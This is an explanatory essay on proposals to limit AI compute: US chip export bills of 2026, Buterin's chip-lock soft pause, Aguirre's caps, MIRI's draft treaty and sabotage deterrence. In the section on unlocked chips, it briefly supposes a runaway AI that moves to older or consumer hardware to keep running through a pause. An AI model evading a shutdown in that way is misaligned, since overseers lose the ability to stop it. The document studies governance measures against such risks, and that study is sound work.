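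In November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would impose American controls on their companies if negotiations failed.

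On the morning of 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Passage became more likely later that day, when the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. Eastland notes that the measures were not yet law, but that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from that year's bill.

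On 17 November, the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies have used computing power to train AI. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate chip rentals directly. The Senate has also passed a bill that would reward people who report chip smuggling with 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

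These measures change who gets chips. If China buys fewer, Nvidia can sell the rest elsewhere, and the world's total stays the same. A tracking system could later help enforce a worldwide limit, but the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad, and American companies own most AI compute.

### Four ways to limit AI itself

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed giving the world the ability to cut its available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He calls this a soft pause. He would first make people legally liable for harm their AI causes, and would want the ability to pause only if liability was not enough.

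Every industrial AI chip would contain a component that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the signers could not keep one country's chips running while stopping the rest. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

A soft pause would stop the locked chips completely but let the exempt ones run as fast as before, so a 99% cut in compute would not slow each AI to a hundredth of its speed. Such a cut would leave 200,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. By Carlsmith's central estimate, these could run 400,000 minds at human speed.

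Aguirre would instead limit each AI system. His first cap would allow at most 10²⁷ operations to produce any output, including all the training that led to it. No existing system had reached that total when he chose it. His second cap would allow a system to perform at most 10²⁰ operations per second. Under his plan, the United States would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the first cap, and then negotiate an international agreement with an agency to enforce it.

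The second cap restricts total throughput rather than speed. At 16-bit precision, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its 8-bit rate, so the cap allows a system about 100,000 of these chips. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about two trillion operations per token. A stream of 750 tokens per second would therefore take 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the system could run more than 60,000 such streams at once. The cap would limit how many streams an operator could run, but each could be as fast as the hardware allowed.

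Scher and colleagues set much lower limits, but only on training. Their draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

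To enforce this, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so anyone who stayed below the cluster limit could break the training ban only very slowly.

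The draft does not limit how fast or how widely people run existing AIs. Its designers warn that if someone had already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need to control its use too. The cluster limit would not deprive such an AI of compute if it was small enough. For example, Kimi K2.6 fits on a server with eight H100s, which would be legal and unmonitored, while Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s, which would exceed the limit.

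In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose restraining AI projects through the threat of sabotage instead of agreed limits. They argue that a country would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival close to dominating the world through AI. The country could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, then physically attack the data centres if those failed. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

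Sabotage needs no treaty, but a country must find the project in time and correctly judge how dangerous it is. A mistake could start a war over an ordinary data centre. Scher and colleagues also keep force as a last resort, and they want chips in fewer places partly so that governments could disable them more easily.

| Proposal | Limit on speed | Limit on size | Limit on total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
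| Buterin's soft pause | None | None | A cut of 90–99% for one or two years |
| Aguirre's caps | 10²⁰ operations per second for each system, which limits throughput | 10²⁷ operations behind any output | None |
| MIRI's draft treaty | None | 10²⁴ operations for new training | None, but inspectors watch clusters larger than 16 H100s |
| Threat of sabotage | None | None | Damage to one rival's data centres |

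### How fast a cap wears off

If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a limit on hardware gradually loses its effect. Suppose a cut leaves a fraction *f* of the original compute. The remaining chips can do everything the original stock could do after

ln(1/*f*) / ln *g*

years. The estimates for training that Genewein and colleagues reviewed range from three- to sixfold, and Aguirre cites a slower gain of 2.5 times per year for image recognition.

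| Efficiency gain per year | 90% cut undone after | 99% cut undone after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Buterin similarly guesses that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, and he calls his proposal a stopgap.

A 99% cut would therefore still have some effect at the end of a two-year pause. The remaining 1% of chips would do as much as 9% of the original stock if gains were threefold a year, or 36% if they were sixfold. The effect of a 90% cut would have almost worn off by then with threefold gains, and completely with sixfold gains.

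These times assume that research on algorithms continues at its usual pace. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a deep cut in compute would also slow the progress that offsets it. If the yearly gain, measured in doublings, fell by half, offsetting a 99% cut would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2, or 5.1 instead of 2.6. If the gain fell to a tenth, it would take 42 or 26 years. Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth, because estimates of how well thinking can replace compute in research vary widely.

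Ending the pause could also be dangerous. If the signers unlocked the chips after a 99% cut, the compute in use would rise a hundredfold within days. If algorithms had become nine times more efficient during the pause, the world would go from running 9% as much AI as before the pause to running nine times as much. The signers could avoid this jump only by unlocking the chips in stages, which shared signatures are designed to prevent.

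A cap on training weakens in the same way. If the operations needed fall threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 1.2 × 10²² in four years. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored could do that in about nine days. Governments could lower the limits each year, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which the draft's designers think would be wrong even if it were possible.

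The proposed treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, because such research can reduce the computation AI needs. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and suggests checking on them through interviews, informers and intelligence work. Efficiency improves threefold a year on average, but it can also jump suddenly. By one estimate the proposal cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself. Research is much harder to observe than a data centre, so this ban would probably be the weakest part of the treaty.

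### Chips and countries outside the agreement

A lock on new chips would not affect chips already sold unless their owners installed it. If the world's stock kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. The signers could cut compute by 90% after 2.1 years and by 99% after 4.2. So a government that wanted to be able to impose Buterin's pause in 2030 would have had to require locks by about 2026.

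The old chips would still exist, though. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Twenty million H100-equivalents would be more than enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through sales records, power consumption, surprise inspections and informers, and they expect that intelligence agencies already know where the largest data centres are.

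Unlocked chips are a particular problem for an all-or-nothing pause. If a runaway AI had moved to older or consumer hardware, the pause would shut down the defenders' data centres and leave the AI running. Buterin argues that cutting compute by 90% or 99% could decide whether a runaway AI wins a fast-moving fight with people. That is plausible if the AI depends on locked chips.

Countries outside an agreement could also keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and threatening sanctions against those that refuse to join. A country that refused would struggle to replace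 ASML and TSMC, which makes this approach more realistic than it would be for most technologies.

Export controls may weaken that advantage by giving China more reason to build its own chipmaking industry. The Match Act is meant to prevent this by denying China the equipment it would need. Buterin objects that such controls depend on trusting one's own side and not the other, and he would prefer limits that apply equally to everyone.

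### Who would control the switch?

Whoever could switch off the world's AI chips would have enormous power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse central data centres and lists of researchers. They reply that without a treaty, a private company is likely to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This answers the objection only for people who expect superintelligence soon and think someone could control it. For everyone else, the treaty would certainly give governments new powers, but the danger it is meant to prevent is uncertain.

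The proposals divide this power differently. The draft treaty would give the United States and China a veto each. Aguirre suggests that a chip could require signatures from several authorities, and that regulators could see how much computation a company uses without seeing its data. Buterin's shared signatures would make it hard for governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

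The same rule would prevent exemptions for hospitals and scientists. A 99% cut would also stop a lot of work unrelated to the leading AI developers. Buterin argues that having the ability to pause would do developers little harm, but using it would do a lot of harm. MIRI's treaty would be easier on ordinary users, who could keep the AIs they already have, and it allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But users would lose any benefits from better models, possibly for decades.

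Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that governments were not ready to accept such a treaty, and proposed starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about AI projects. The American measures of late 2026 had support from both parties because they promised an advantage over China. A worldwide limit would instead require the United States to restrict its own companies and let Chinese inspectors into their data centres.
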